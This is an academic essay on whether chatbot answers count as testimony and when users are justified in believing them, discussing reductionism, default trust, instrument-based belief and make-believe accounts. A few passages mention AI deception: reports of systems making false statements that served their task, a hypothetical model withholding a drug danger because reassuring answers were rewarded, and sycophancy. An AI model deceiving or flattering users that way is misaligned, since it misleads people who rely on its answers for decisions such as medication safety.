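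The parrot is an awkward example for Sparrow and Flenady's stronger claim, that AI output is worthless unless someone vouches for it. If the parrot's squawks reliably accompany red things, they are evidence of red things, whether or not anyone has vouched for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis. They would say that she has then taken responsibility for the outputs herself. But her vouching is only as good as her evidence that the machine is reliable, and that evidence is what gives her a reason to believe. Their argument may show that AI output is not testimony, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim.

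It is also doubtful that assertion requires moral responsibility. If a four-year-old runs indoors and says that her brother has fallen into the pond, she has surely told her parents something, though no one would hold her fully responsible for getting it wrong. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that adults hold children partly responsible and are teaching them to be more so. Users also correct chatbots, and developers retrain them, but few people would call this holding a chatbot responsible.

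Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT may not even have the concept of red, since it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on responsibility alone.

### Vouching, trusting and relying

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view, which holds that a speaker's willingness to answer for a claim is what gives the hearer a reason to believe it. A colleague's wet umbrella is evidence that it is raining, whatever he wants me to think. If he tells me that it is raining, he gives me his word. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that this kind of reason differs essentially from ordinary evidence because it depends on an assurance that the speaker freely gives. The hearer believes the speaker, not just the statement. Hinchman describes telling as inviting someone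 to trust.

If the view is right, and nothing in a chatbot can give its word, then its users never get this kind of reason. But people often vouch for things that are false, and Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, point out that the view's defenders still have to explain why an assurance supports the truth of what the speaker says. The view also has trouble with eavesdroppers. Someone at the next table who overhears my colleague has received no assurance from him, but she seems to have as good a reason as I do to take a coat. Moran could say that she is using my colleague's statement as evidence, but then a chatbot's user could use its answers as evidence too.

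The assurance view relies on a distinction between trusting and merely relying. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame, but a speedometer that fails does not. Paul Faulkner draws the line slightly differently. In predictive trust, I depend on you to do something and predict that you will. In affective trust, I also expect my dependence to move you to do it. The lost traveller, for example, may expect her need to move the stranger to answer carefully. A chatbot may also answer more carefully when a user types that she is lost, but this would fit Faulkner's description of affective trust only if her need were its reason for taking care.

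Betrayal also seems to require a source that could have been insincere. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine could not be. He thought that if something interrupts the connection between a machine's inner state and its output, the machine has broken down, not lied. Billy Wheeler, by contrast, treats the ability to deceive or withhold information as the test of whether something can testify, and argues that some machines pass it. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had this ability. That doubt is now harder to maintain, because researchers have since documented AI systems producing false statements that served the task they were working on.

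TsviBT (2025) objects more broadly, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that nobody stands behind a model's text as a person stands behind her assertions. When a person asserts something, others can question her, track how often she is right, and watch her view change as she investigates further. The essay mainly criticizes people who publish a model's text as if they had written it. The objection is persuasive in that case, because a reader who thinks she is hearing from a person will misjudge what she is reading.

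The argument is less persuasive about users who know they are reading a chatbot's answer. They can ask follow-up questions, and many people keep records of how often a given model is right, which nobody does for a stranger. A commenter on the essay compared two posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture and that anyone can check by computer. The second contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If both posts turned out to be AI output, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. So how much it matters that no person is behind the text depends on whether the reader is relying on someone having witnessed what it describes.

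Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a related conclusion from ethics. Cooperative speakers show respect for their listeners by caring about getting things right for them, and we owe these speakers respect in return. We do not owe language models that kind of respect, so they cannot be cooperative speakers. Reductionists can accept all of this, because they do not think that trust, in Baier's sense, is what justifies believing people.

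### Sources that do not believe or know

AI systems may also have no beliefs, but people may still be able to learn from them. Lackey gives the example of Stella, a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. If Stella's pupils can learn about evolution from her because her statements are reliable, people could learn just as well from a reliable chatbot that has no beliefs.

But Stella lacks only one belief. She understands the sentences, thinks she ought to teach them, and would have to answer to the school if she got them wrong. Her case shows that a speaker doesn't have to believe the particular thing she says, but that is far from showing that a source doesn't need a mind. Someone could also say that the pupils are learning from the textbooks' authors, who do believe in evolution, and that Stella only passes on what they wrote.

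This reply assumes that knowledge has to come from someone who has it. Philosophers call principles of this sort counter-closure principles. The version for inference holds that a person cannot come to know a conclusion solely by deducing it from a premise she does not know. The version for testimony holds that a hearer cannot come to know something solely on a speaker's word unless the speaker knows it. If the testimony version is true and AI systems know nothing, nobody can gain knowledge from their testimony.

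Ted Warfield gave a well-known counterexample to the version for inference. A lecturer counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. In fact there are 52, because one person changed seats and he counted her twice. He doesn't know that there are 53 people, since it is false, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts. (Defenders of the principle reply that he is really relying on a nearby truth, such as that there are about 53.)

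If knowing something requires believing it, Stella is a counterexample to the version for testimony. A defender can instead claim only that somebody earlier in the chain must have known. A chatbot that repeats a warning from a drug leaflet meets this condition, but a system that correctly predicts a dangerous interaction between two drugs that no one has ever combined does not, because nobody earlier in the chain knew about the interaction.

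Whether AI systems know anything depends partly on what knowledge is. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria, which concern how dependably a process produces truths, but fail internalist ones, which require access to the grounds for a belief. If so, a strict reliabilist might accept the counter-closure principle and still count a chatbot as a source of testimonial knowledge.

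Even if the principle is true and AI systems know nothing, users could still learn from a chatbot the way they learn the temperature from a thermometer. The thermometer knows nothing, but people infer the temperature from its reading and what they know about the device. The principle also concerns knowledge rather than justification, and a hearer can be justified in believing a speaker who turns out not to know.

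### Reading an answer like a gauge

A person forms an instrument-based belief by relying on a device's reading. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) discusses three accounts of how such beliefs amount to knowledge. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections to it. Ernest Sosa requires a rational basis for relying on it, which usually grows as the instrument keeps giving correct results. Alan Millar emphasises the user's ability to recognise what a reading indicates. For example, a half-full tank causes the fuel gauge to point to the middle, and a driver who knows gauges can see from the needle that the tank is half full.

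Freiman thinks these accounts fit chatbots badly because they assess the device and the user's perception of it, but neglect the content of what she comes to believe and her dependence on other people. A driver has to turn the position of a needle into a claim about fuel, but a chatbot's answer is already worded as a claim. The needle also tracks a single quantity, while a chatbot's answers do not. An answer about the Battle of Hastings depends on chroniclers, historians and whoever wrote the training documents, while an answer about antibiotics depends on different people. Twenty correct answers about medieval battles are therefore weak evidence that the next answer on antibiotics will be correct. This makes a chatbot's reliability much harder to establish than a fuel gauge's, but it doesn't show that reliability is the wrong thing to ask about.

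Freiman's first remedy was a new category, technology-based belief, which recognises that the source is not human while keeping the content of its sentences in view. Iizuka objected that this was only a rough sketch, with no account of when such beliefs are justified. The following year Freiman proposed the more definite notion of AI-testimony, with three conditions:

- the output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one;
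- an AI system generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved; and
- receiving it feels to the user much like receiving the same testimony from a person.

The second condition excludes a recorded station announcement. It also excludes a phone reading out a text message from the user's brother, which is the brother's testimony. Bell thinks the condition excludes too much. Suppose a student picks the best of several AI essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands it in as her own. The professor can tell that an AI wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay looks like an interesting case of AI-testimony, but it may not count as one because a human selected it.

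A more serious gap is that none of the conditions mentions reliability. Under Freiman's full definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this would count a chatbot's lucky guess about the two medicines as knowledge. The category describes the kind of answer the woman has received, but she would still need other grounds for deciding whether to believe it.

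Iizuka focuses on the user rather than the source. A user who takes a chatbot's answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, and the conditions for justified belief in testimony apply. If she instead infers something different from the answer, she regards the chatbot as an instrument. For example, a man who sets his clock ten minutes ahead to avoid being late can read 1:55 and know that it is 1:45. Similarly, Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated philosophical terms such as "defeat" into Japanese in predictable ways, so a user who knows the pattern can substitute the right words. A source used this way need not be accurate, but it must be stable, so a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless.

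Iizuka calculates how much a good filter could help with answers that people take at face value. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 statements are true, and a user sorts true from false correctly 90% of the time. She will believe 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones, so about 93% of what she believes will be true. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter this well, and warns that people who unconsciously treat a chatbot as human may look for the wrong signs. Filtering doesn't help a user who cannot tell true answers from false ones, which is roughly the position of a patient who knows no pharmacology. She would accept 30 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, so only 60% of her beliefs would be true, the same as if she had believed everything.

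Iizuka is right that people use chatbots both as sources of testimony and as instruments. But how a user regards a source can't by itself determine what she needs to be justified in believing it. For example, someone who regarded a broken thermometer as an honest friend would not thereby be justified in believing its readings.

### Make-believe and modelling

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) starts from the more radical position that a chatbot's sentences literally mean nothing. Standard theories of meaning require words to have the right causal links to things in the world, or a speaker who intends to communicate, or a speaker following conventions she could have broken. Mallory argues that present chatbots meet none of these requirements. But someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has plainly learned something.

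Mallory's explanation is that users play a game of make-believe in which the output is a character's speech. People often pretend in order to learn about the real world. If I say that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, I am asking you to imagine Italy as a boot so that you can find Crotone. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He attributed such reactions to delusion. Mallory thinks the secretary may only have been imagining a therapist, while still believing that ELIZA was a program.

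Pretending that a chatbot is speaking helps its user only if its outputs match the world, just as picturing Italy as a boot helps you find Crotone only because Italy is shaped like one. The pretence gives the user no reason to think the outputs match. Mallory accepts that different bots deserve different levels of credence and compares them with scientific instruments. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Ruyant and notes that the same words can be correct within the make-believe but false about the world. Ruyant limits his claim to systems whose training includes no direct input from the world. The woman with the two medicines is also probably not playing a game when she swallows the tablets.

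Bell is less receptive to new categories because they do little to answer practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe when they disagree. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, unless the two obviously differ in some way that matters to the question. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) also rejects Freiman's additional category, but for the opposite reason, arguing that we can simply accept AI testimony as testimony.

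Bell adapts an account of scientific analogy by the philosopher Mary Hesse. On this account, we may carry a conclusion over from a model to its target if the two share observable features, those features are responsible for the conclusion in the model, and no known difference between model and target would interfere. The account works well for choosing between rival sources. We judge human experts by their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. AI systems also have track records and biases, and we can check whether they agree with each other.

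The method works much less well for the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists. Bell lists beliefs, sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong among the human features that AI systems lack. Reid's case for default trust depends on speakers' natural truthfulness, Burge's Acceptance Principle on the source being rational, and the assurance view on the speaker giving her word. The analogy between people and AI systems is weakest on these points, so we can't assume that a right to believe people by default carries over to machines.

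### When people believe only some of what an AI says

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, accuses users of treating a chatbot's answers as testimony only when it suits them. When a chatbot gives the date of a battle or finds a flaw in an argument, they treat it as an informant. They challenge it, accept its corrections and cite it. When it says it finds a problem interesting, they dismiss the statement as a pattern from its training data, though the date came from training data too. Petruzella adds that people often accept a chatbot's denial that it has feelings while explaining away its claims to have them, even though training shapes both. Petruzella suspects that people stop treating chatbots as informants when doing so might create moral obligations.

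Petruzella considers a fairly good reply at length. Historians examined evidence about the battle, their work entered the training text, and we can check the chatbot's answer against other records. But the feelings described in the training text are human, and they are no evidence about a machine's. Petruzella answers that we believe other people's reports of pain without any such independent check, and that researchers might find indirect checks for AI, for example by comparing a model's reports with its internal activity. Until such checks work, a record of accuracy about history gives us little reason to believe reports about inner states, just as a thermometer's accuracy about temperature is no reason to use it to measure humidity.

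The charge about denials is harder to answer. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used forty items to track how models described themselves during training. The standard denial was almost absent from the text that the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. Šekrst proposes to treat a self-report as evidence only if it refers to the state it describes and that state helps to cause it. This is the kind of principle Petruzella asks for, and it gives no special standing to denials, since a denial learned from example dialogues is no better evidence than a claim, learned from novels, to have feelings.

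### What the label decides

If a chatbot's answer is an instrument reading, its user needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Sosa thinks we may trust our senses by default, as a gift of evolution, but need a rational basis for accepting what an instrument indicates. The woman with the two medicines would then be in the position that reductionists describe. She would need positive reasons to think the chatbot reliable about drug interactions, not just an absence of reasons for doubt. On Sosa's view, though, she may find those reasons more easily than a strict reductionist would allow, because she can learn from other people that an instrument is reliable. Most of us have never tested a thermometer and rely on the seller's word.

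Someone who classifies AI output as an instrument reading can still be an anti-reductionist about human testimony. She can believe a stranger's directions by default but ask for evidence before relying on directions from her phone.

If the answer is testimony, whether the woman is justified in believing it still depends on which theory of testimony is right. Reductionists will ask for evidence that the chatbot is reliable, as they would for any speaker. Anti-reductionists may let her believe it unless she has reason to doubt it, but only if their grounds for trusting people also hold for a language model. Reid would have to find something in the model like a natural tendency to tell the truth, and Burge would have to show that its sentences come from a rational source.

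## Arguments that AI may be trusted by default

Burge's account of default trust is the easiest to extend to machines because it depends on the nature of reason, not on anything specific to humans. Someone who doubts that chatbots can reason could appeal instead to the people who wrote the training text, to what training selects for, or to how often good models are right. In each case, she has to show that users may believe an AI system without evidence that it is reliable, as long as they have no reason to doubt it.

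### Reason without sincerity

Applied to a chatbot, Burge's argument runs as follows:

1. The chatbot's answer is an intelligible statement that presents something as true.
2. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
3. A rational source is competent and sincere unless something interferes, so rationality is a sign of truth.
4. The user may therefore accept the answer unless she has stronger reasons not to.

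Burge thought meaningful statements indicate reason because they have to come from a being with beliefs and intentions. When he wrote in 1993, almost nothing except a person could produce a fluent paragraph on an arbitrary subject. Chatbots are now intelligible too, and many write out steps of reasoning before they answer. But a model trained to continue human text can produce fluent text whether or not it has beliefs, so fluency is weaker evidence of a mind than it used to be.

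Even a rational chatbot, one that weighs evidence, draws valid conclusions and corrects its mistakes, might still not tell its users the truth. Graham argued against Burge that reason can aim at true beliefs for the reasoner without aiming to pass them on. If two scientists are competing for a prize and the evidence favours one scientist's hypothesis, both ought to believe it, but it doesn't follow that the other scientist has to announce the result.

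Graham considers whether the kind of reason that governs beliefs, which aims at truth, might also aim at true assertions, since assertions express beliefs. He rejects this because an assertion is still an action, whatever it expresses.

The gap between reaching the right answer and reporting it may be wider in an AI system than in a person, because a developer can train a model to work out the answer and separately train what it says. A model could reason correctly that two medicines are dangerous together, then leave the danger out of its reply because reassuring replies earned higher ratings in training.

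Burge answered the problem of lying by arguing that a hearer may presume that no special interest is influencing the speaker unless she sees a sign of one. His defender could add that a chatbot has fewer such interests than most people, since it has no career or marriage to protect. But the company behind it does have interests, and DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, suggests that a user may have a defeater simply because the company's final motive is money and not truth. This seems too weak a reason, since newspapers and private doctors need money too, and we don't think that this alone makes them unbelievable. The motive would matter more if the company stood to gain from a particular answer, for example because it sold advertising to the maker of the antibiotic.

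The claim that chatbots have no interests also creates a problem for the defender of default trust. A chatbot too simple to have aims cannot lie, but it probably isn't the kind of rational source Burge had in mind. If a chatbot does have aims, it can have reasons to mislead people, and we know much less about its aims than about a stranger's.

Even a sincere reasoner needs good information. Graham makes this point using Alvin Goldman's distinction between conditional and unconditional reliability. Deduction is conditionally reliable because it leads to true conclusions if the premises are true. Human testimony similarly depends on perception, and a chatbot that answers without looking anything up depends on its training documents. If the danger of combining two medicines rarely appears in those documents, the chatbot could reason perfectly well and still conclude that the combination is safe.

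Graham leaves open the possibility that contingent facts about human social life, not the nature of reason, explain our right to believe other people by default. If so, that right would not automatically extend to Martians or language models.

### Passing on what people have said

When a phone reads out a text message from a woman's brother, she believes her brother and needs no opinion about whether the phone is rational. Perhaps a chatbot is a more complicated version of the phone. People wrote its training text, and readers may believe those people by default. If the model only passes on what they wrote, its users may believe it too.

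In his 1998 paper *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, Burge made a related argument that starts from memory. A mathematician who proves a small result on Monday and uses it on Tuesday doesn't first test how reliable her memory is. Her ground for believing the result is still Monday's proof, not some fact about her brain. Burge called memory a resource for reason, and held that we may rely on such resources unless we have grounds for doubt. Trusting a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

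Burge thought that people may rely on some computers in the way they rely on memory. In the 1970s, two mathematicians used a program to check 1,834 cases in a proof about colouring maps, more than anyone could check by hand. On his view, the program carried out their reasoning for them, so they had a right to accept its printout without first showing that computers are reliable. They would have lost this right if they had discovered that the machine was faulty.

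A language model usually does more than pass on human reasoning. Burge, quoted by Malmgren, says that a purely preservative process "introduces no subject matter" and adds no support of its own. A phone fits this definition, and a chatbot that quotes a leaflet word for word comes close. But most chatbot answers combine material from many documents, by writers who may have disagreed, into a sentence that none of them wrote, so the user can't be relying on the word of a person who said it.

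In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey raise a different problem, which is that nobody can follow a trained language model from question to answer. They therefore deny that it is carrying out our reasoning. They agree with Burge about the map program because its makers understood the method it automated and could in principle have said at any moment which map it was checking and how. A good track record can still give us inductive grounds for believing a language model, as it can for an instrument.

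Memory is opaque too. The mathematician doesn't know how her brain stored Monday's result, and Burge doesn't require her to find out. This is a fair objection to requiring that everything we rely on be transparent. But memory is supposed to give back what went into it. If the mathematician found that hers had begun to supply results she had never proved, she would want to check them, however plausible they looked.

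*Grounding Without Corrective Control* defends a more modest version of the idea that models pass on human testimony. On this account, a model inherits the products of people telling each other things, but not the standing of a person who takes responsibility for what they tell others. This inheritance can still make the model's answers more accurate, but only if people corrected the original texts against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive the selection of documents and the training. If pharmacologists found that a warning was mistaken and rewrote the reference books, a model trained on the new editions could benefit from their work. A model trained on propaganda also inherits human testimony, but people corrected those texts to fit the party line rather than the facts.

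The same paper predicts that models will learn general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and author lists. A chatbot could therefore be right about how a type of antibiotic behaves but wrong about which study showed it. Corrections made after training cannot affect the model's answers unless the system looks them up or someone supplies them.

The argument works best when a chatbot finds a document and repeats its contents, because the user is then believing whoever wrote the document and relying on the chatbot only to copy it accurately. When a chatbot composes an answer from what it absorbed in training, the fact that people wrote its training data gives the user much less reason to believe the answer.

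### What training selects for

People rely on their eyes without testing them first. One explanation is that evolution and learning shaped human vision to represent the world accurately, and that it does so reliably in the conditions that shaped it. A defender of AI could argue that training does the same for chatbots:

1. If some process shaped a capacity to produce truths, and the capacity does so reliably in normal conditions, people may rely on its normal output without evidence that it is reliable.
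2. Training shapes chatbots to give true answers, and they do so reliably in normal conditions.
3. This answer is a chatbot's normal output in normal conditions.
4. So the user may rely on it without such evidence.

On Graham's account, an effect becomes a thing's function if producing that effect helps explain why the thing is there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. AI training is somewhat similar, since it strengthens whatever habits earned a reward.

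We therefore need to know what developers rewarded the system for. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a sycophantic system accurately tracks the wrong target, which is what the user seems to want to hear. Developers reward some answers for pleasing raters and others for passing automatic checks, so telling the truth is probably one of a chatbot's several functions. The case for truth-telling being a function is stronger in mathematics than in advice about one patient's medicines.

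Even if developers selected only for truth, a model's answers might not be mostly true. Graham's rabbits survive with an alarm that may be wrong more often than right, and a baseball player who hits .350 is among the best in the league but fails nearly two times out of three. Training could likewise favour a model that got most hard questions wrong, because it still got more of them right than the alternatives did.

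The argument above allows for this by requiring that chatbots be reliable, but not that users know they are. But suppose two women ask two chatbots the same question and get the same reply. One chatbot was trained to match accurate drug labels and the other to please. By this standard, at most one of the women is entitled to believe the reply, and neither can tell which. The argument may be right about who is justified, but it would not help either woman decide what to believe.

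The comparison with eyesight also overlooks that a chatbot, unlike my eyes, belongs to somebody else. On Burge's view, it is the hearer's own capacity to understand and accept what others say that must be reliable in normal conditions. Graham takes those conditions to include both the evolution of language and the circumstances in which the hearer learned to talk. Today's adults learned to talk from people.

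So a chatbot may take its user outside normal conditions, as a community of habitual liars would. Someone who thinks a person wrote a chatbot's text could keep her entitlement to believe it, because she has no reason to think that anything has changed. But a woman who opens a chatbot knows she is talking to a machine, so she may lose that entitlement. If her young daughter learns to talk partly by talking to reliable machines, normal conditions for the daughter might include them. The daughter would then be entitled to trust AI by default, but her mother would not. This is odd, but it does seem to follow from the account.

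### Better than a stranger

Most people who trust chatbots would probably give a simpler argument, based on accuracy. A lost traveller is justified in believing the first person she meets. A good chatbot is right more often than a random passer-by about medicine, law, history and many other subjects, though perhaps not about current local facts such as street closures. It would be strange if she could believe the passer-by by default but not the more accurate chatbot.

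But she may have learned that the chatbot is more accurate by checking its answers or seeing how it performed in tests. Either would give her a positive reason to think it reliable, which is what reductionists say she needs. If she believes the chatbot because of its record, she isn't trusting it by default. A reductionist could accept everything she says and add that she has better grounds for believing the chatbot than for believing the stranger.

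An anti-reductionist can reply that philosophers need the evidence but the traveller doesn't. Burge held that ordinary people are entitled to rely on perception and on each other, even if only philosophers can explain why. Similarly, test results might show that believing chatbots is a good policy, which users could then follow without knowing about the results.

This reply is coherent, but the policy needs to be specific about which chatbots and subjects it covers. A policy of believing any chatbot about anything is easy to follow, but it would have people believe inaccurate chatbots too. Limiting it to accurate chatbots, on the subjects they are accurate about, would make it good advice, but nobody could follow it without the kind of evidence the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

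The argument also assumes that the traveller's right to believe the stranger comes from his accuracy. Reid and Burge explained that right differently, so they could consistently say that she may believe him by default but needs evidence before believing a source that is right more often. DuVall imagines two laboratories that produce equally accurate results, one by careful science and the other by consulting a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. DuVall thinks that we ought to trust the careful laboratory more, and perhaps shouldn't trust the other at all. The second claim is doubtful, because it would be stubborn not to believe the toy if we knew it had been right for years. But we would want to see its record first, while we might give the careful laboratory some credit without seeing one, which suggests that default trust depends on more than accuracy.

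DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier. In the best case, it meets eight of eleven criteria for expertise, including track record. DuVall finds this puzzling because we would expect to be able to believe an expert in quantum mechanics about the weather. It is less puzzling if the criteria are positive reasons to believe the model. A user who has checked a model's record in physics has evidence about its answers there, but could have none about its answers on other subjects.

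DuVall also argues that language models fail even by anti-reductionist standards. Those standards require a hearer to stay alert for signs of trouble, and a chatbot has no face or voice to monitor. The thought that it chooses its words by probability might also be a permanent reason for doubt. Neither point is very persuasive. People believe letters from strangers, which have no face or voice either. A doctor's diagnosis would sound no more reassuring if we described it as the firing of nerve cells. DuVall has a better point about how we judge people. When someone tells us something surprising, we can ask whether we would have reached the same belief in their position. It is much harder to put ourselves in the position of a language model.

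### The notebook from another planet

Jennifer Lackey tests default trust with an example in which the source, an alien, is much stranger than a chatbot. A man named Sam is walking in a forest when he sees the alien drop a book. He can tell she is from another planet but knows nothing about her kind. The book looks like a diary and seems to be in English. Sam reads on its first page that tigers ate some of the writer's people while they were exploring Earth, and he believes it. Lackey stipulates that the statement is true and that the writer is reliable.

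Lackey thinks Sam's belief is plainly irrational. For all he knows, the aliens customarily deceive others, or their diaries are what we would call science fiction. Their language might look exactly like English but use "not" to affirm things. Lackey argues that Sam has no defeater, because he has no evidence for any of these possibilities. If he still isn't justified, then having no reason for doubt cannot be enough to justify a belief.

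Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* replies that Sam does have a defeater. Like most adults, he knows many of the ways testimony can go wrong. He also knows he has never dealt with an alien before, so he can't dismiss these possibilities as he would with a human diary. He ought to have doubts, even if he doesn't. Perrine supports this with two variations on the case. If Sam finds the diary lying in the forest and takes it for a human one, he is justified in believing what it says. If Sam is a four-year-old who can read, he is justified in believing it even though he saw the alien, because he has not yet learned what could go wrong.

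Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that Perrine applies Sam's experience selectively. If that experience, all of which comes from human beings, is relevant to aliens, it should reassure Sam as well as worry him. Otherwise, it should do neither.

A reasonable reply is that knowing how something can fail is useful in more situations than knowing how often it fails. Someone who has only driven cars will realise that the brakes on a completely unfamiliar vehicle could fail, even though she won't know how likely that is. Sam can likewise worry about deception without knowing how likely it is.

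But this answer makes Perrine's position hard to distinguish from reductionism in such cases. Sam's doubts persist because he doesn't know how often aliens tell the truth, and he would need evidence about that to resolve his doubts. Perrine insists that a lack of evidence is not a defeater by itself, and the example of the four-year-old shows how the two views differ. But the views will usually agree about an adult who knows she is dealing with a new kind of source. Malagutti thinks only Burge's version of default trust survives the alien example, because it doesn't depend on background information. But that version relies on the link between reason and sincerity that Graham disputes.

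The first people to use ChatGPT in late 2022 were a little like Sam, because they were reading fluent English from a kind of source that hardly anyone had dealt with. Several years of mass use have since removed some of Lackey's worries. People follow chatbots' recipes and instructions, and the results make sense, so we can be confident that chatbots use words like "not" with their usual meanings. Readers can still mistake science fiction for fact, since a chatbot will write a convincing diary of invented events if asked. People also now have a good deal of experience, both good and bad, by which to judge chatbots' honesty and accuracy.

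An ordinary adult who uses a chatbot today is therefore no longer in Sam's position. In a passage that Perrine quotes, Burge allowed that we often need evidence to defeat doubts that threaten our default right to believe. An anti-reductionist could say that the user's experience with chatbots has removed such doubts, so her default right now justifies her beliefs. A reductionist would say that the experience itself justifies them. Both agree that she was unjustified before she had the experience and is justified now. The reductionist's description seems simpler, because it doesn't need a right that had no effect until she had the evidence.

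Her experience is also patchy. Companies keep replacing their models, and what she learned about last year's may not be true of this year's. She may have asked for a hundred recipes but never asked about a medicine. On drug interactions, her position is closer to Sam's than her years of use suggest.

### What default trust would allow the woman to believe

Suppose that some argument for default trust succeeds and covers chatbots. The woman asks whether her blood-pressure tablet interacts with the antibiotic, and the chatbot says that it doesn't. She may believe this straight away, without having tested the chatbot on other medicines or being able to explain why it is reliable. Even if the answer turned out to be false, her belief would still have been justified when she formed it.

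She would lose this right if she came across a defeater, such as the leaflet's warning. Some versions also require her to be alert enough to notice obvious trouble, such as an answer that changes when she repeats the question or confuses her tablet with another drug. This alertness doesn't require her to search for problems, so she could believe the answer before she opened the box.

She should still open it before she swallows anything, because being justified in believing something doesn't justify taking every risk that would be harmless if the belief were true.

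Whether she is justified also depends on what she asked. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* separates medical questions that people can answer from guidelines and records from those that need a current observation or measurement of the patient. Whether two common medicines interact is mostly a question of the first kind, but whether they are safe for her today may depend on how well her kidneys are working, which is not in any document the model learned from. If she is justified in believing the chatbot because of the human testimony behind it, that justification cannot extend to an answer that nobody was in a position to give. Most of what the intensive-care patient wants to know also depends on current observations or measurements.

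Default trust also does little to help her if the pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot. She may believe either of them when she has no reason for doubt, but now each gives her a reason to doubt the other. To choose between them, she needs to know something about how reliable each one is.

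## Arguments that trust in AI needs independent reasons

Reductionists would say that she needed to know this before the pharmacist spoke. Local reductionists would apply the same rule about defeaters to AI as to people. They would also require the user to have positive reasons, not ultimately drawn from testimony, for thinking this system reliable on this kind of question.

A year of good recipes from an AI would not meet condition (a) for a question about antibiotics, but twenty correct answers about drug interactions would come closer. She does not need an opinion about AI in general.

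### Testing a machine and testing a person

Young children are a problem for reductionism about human testimony because they believe their parents before they could have reasons to. But nearly all of today's AI users first learned to talk, read and judge sources from other people, so they can look for reasons before relying on AI. Someone who refused to believe any chatbot without evidence could still learn from parents, teachers and books. Reid's objection that a child without credulity could never start learning is therefore weak when applied to AI, though it will be stronger if children begin to learn language from machines.

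AI is also much easier to test than a person. Testers can ask a language model ten thousand questions with known answers, then ask them again in different words without the model remembering the first round, which nobody can do with a stranger. Copies of a model with the same weights, settings and tools also have the same strengths and weaknesses, unlike two doctors with the same degree, who may know very different things. Testing one copy in a laboratory can therefore provide evidence about another on someone's phone, whereas the traveller has no comparable evidence about the man who tells her the way to her hotel.

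But the evidence goes out of date. Magnus calls chatbots moving targets, because a company can adjust or retrain one between two conversations. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved generally or the company has fixed only that answer. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815 in one answer and 1802 in another, some three centuries after Leonardo painted it. By July it gave 1502, so a judgment based on the March answers would have been out of date.

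Answers also depend on how the user words her question and what she typed before it. A tester may write a clear question with both drug names spelled correctly, while a worried patient may misspell one, leave out the dose and add that she has already taken the tablet. Excellent results on the tester's questions are therefore weaker evidence that the system will answer the patient's question correctly.

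People who don't know an answer often hesitate or become vague, but a chatbot's false sentences can read just as well as its true ones. Heersmink and colleagues asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard, for a short essay with references on the extended mind, the idea that notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's mind. It cited a 2012 book by J. Sutton and P. Levy. No such book exists, but John Sutton and Neil Levy have both written on the subject, so the reference could look right to a student who had vaguely heard of them. One of the researchers knew the literature well enough to spot the mistake.

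These difficulties make (a) harder to meet but don't justify dropping it. Evidence about a source's reliability matters more when the source can change without notice and sounds the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a source

Magnus argues that five methods people already use to judge unfamiliar sources all work badly with chatbots. He first listed these methods when writing about claims on the internet. Readers ask whether the source is an authority, whether it sounds like one, and whether what it says is plausible. They also test it on things they already know and compare it with other sources.

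Magnus thinks a chatbot could not be an authority because it has no concern for truth and models what people say, not the world. He imagines training a language model on records of chess games and on everything people have written about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He acknowledges a counterexample, a small model that researchers trained only on games of Othello and that developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a general chatbot's model of a game would be just one part of its model of all discourse, and the other parts could interfere.

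This argument seems too strong. An atlas has no concern for truth either, but people treat a good one as an authority because of how its makers worked and how reliable readers have found it. A chatbot could become an authority on a subject in the same way. Interference from unrelated text is a danger, but testers can measure how often it causes errors.

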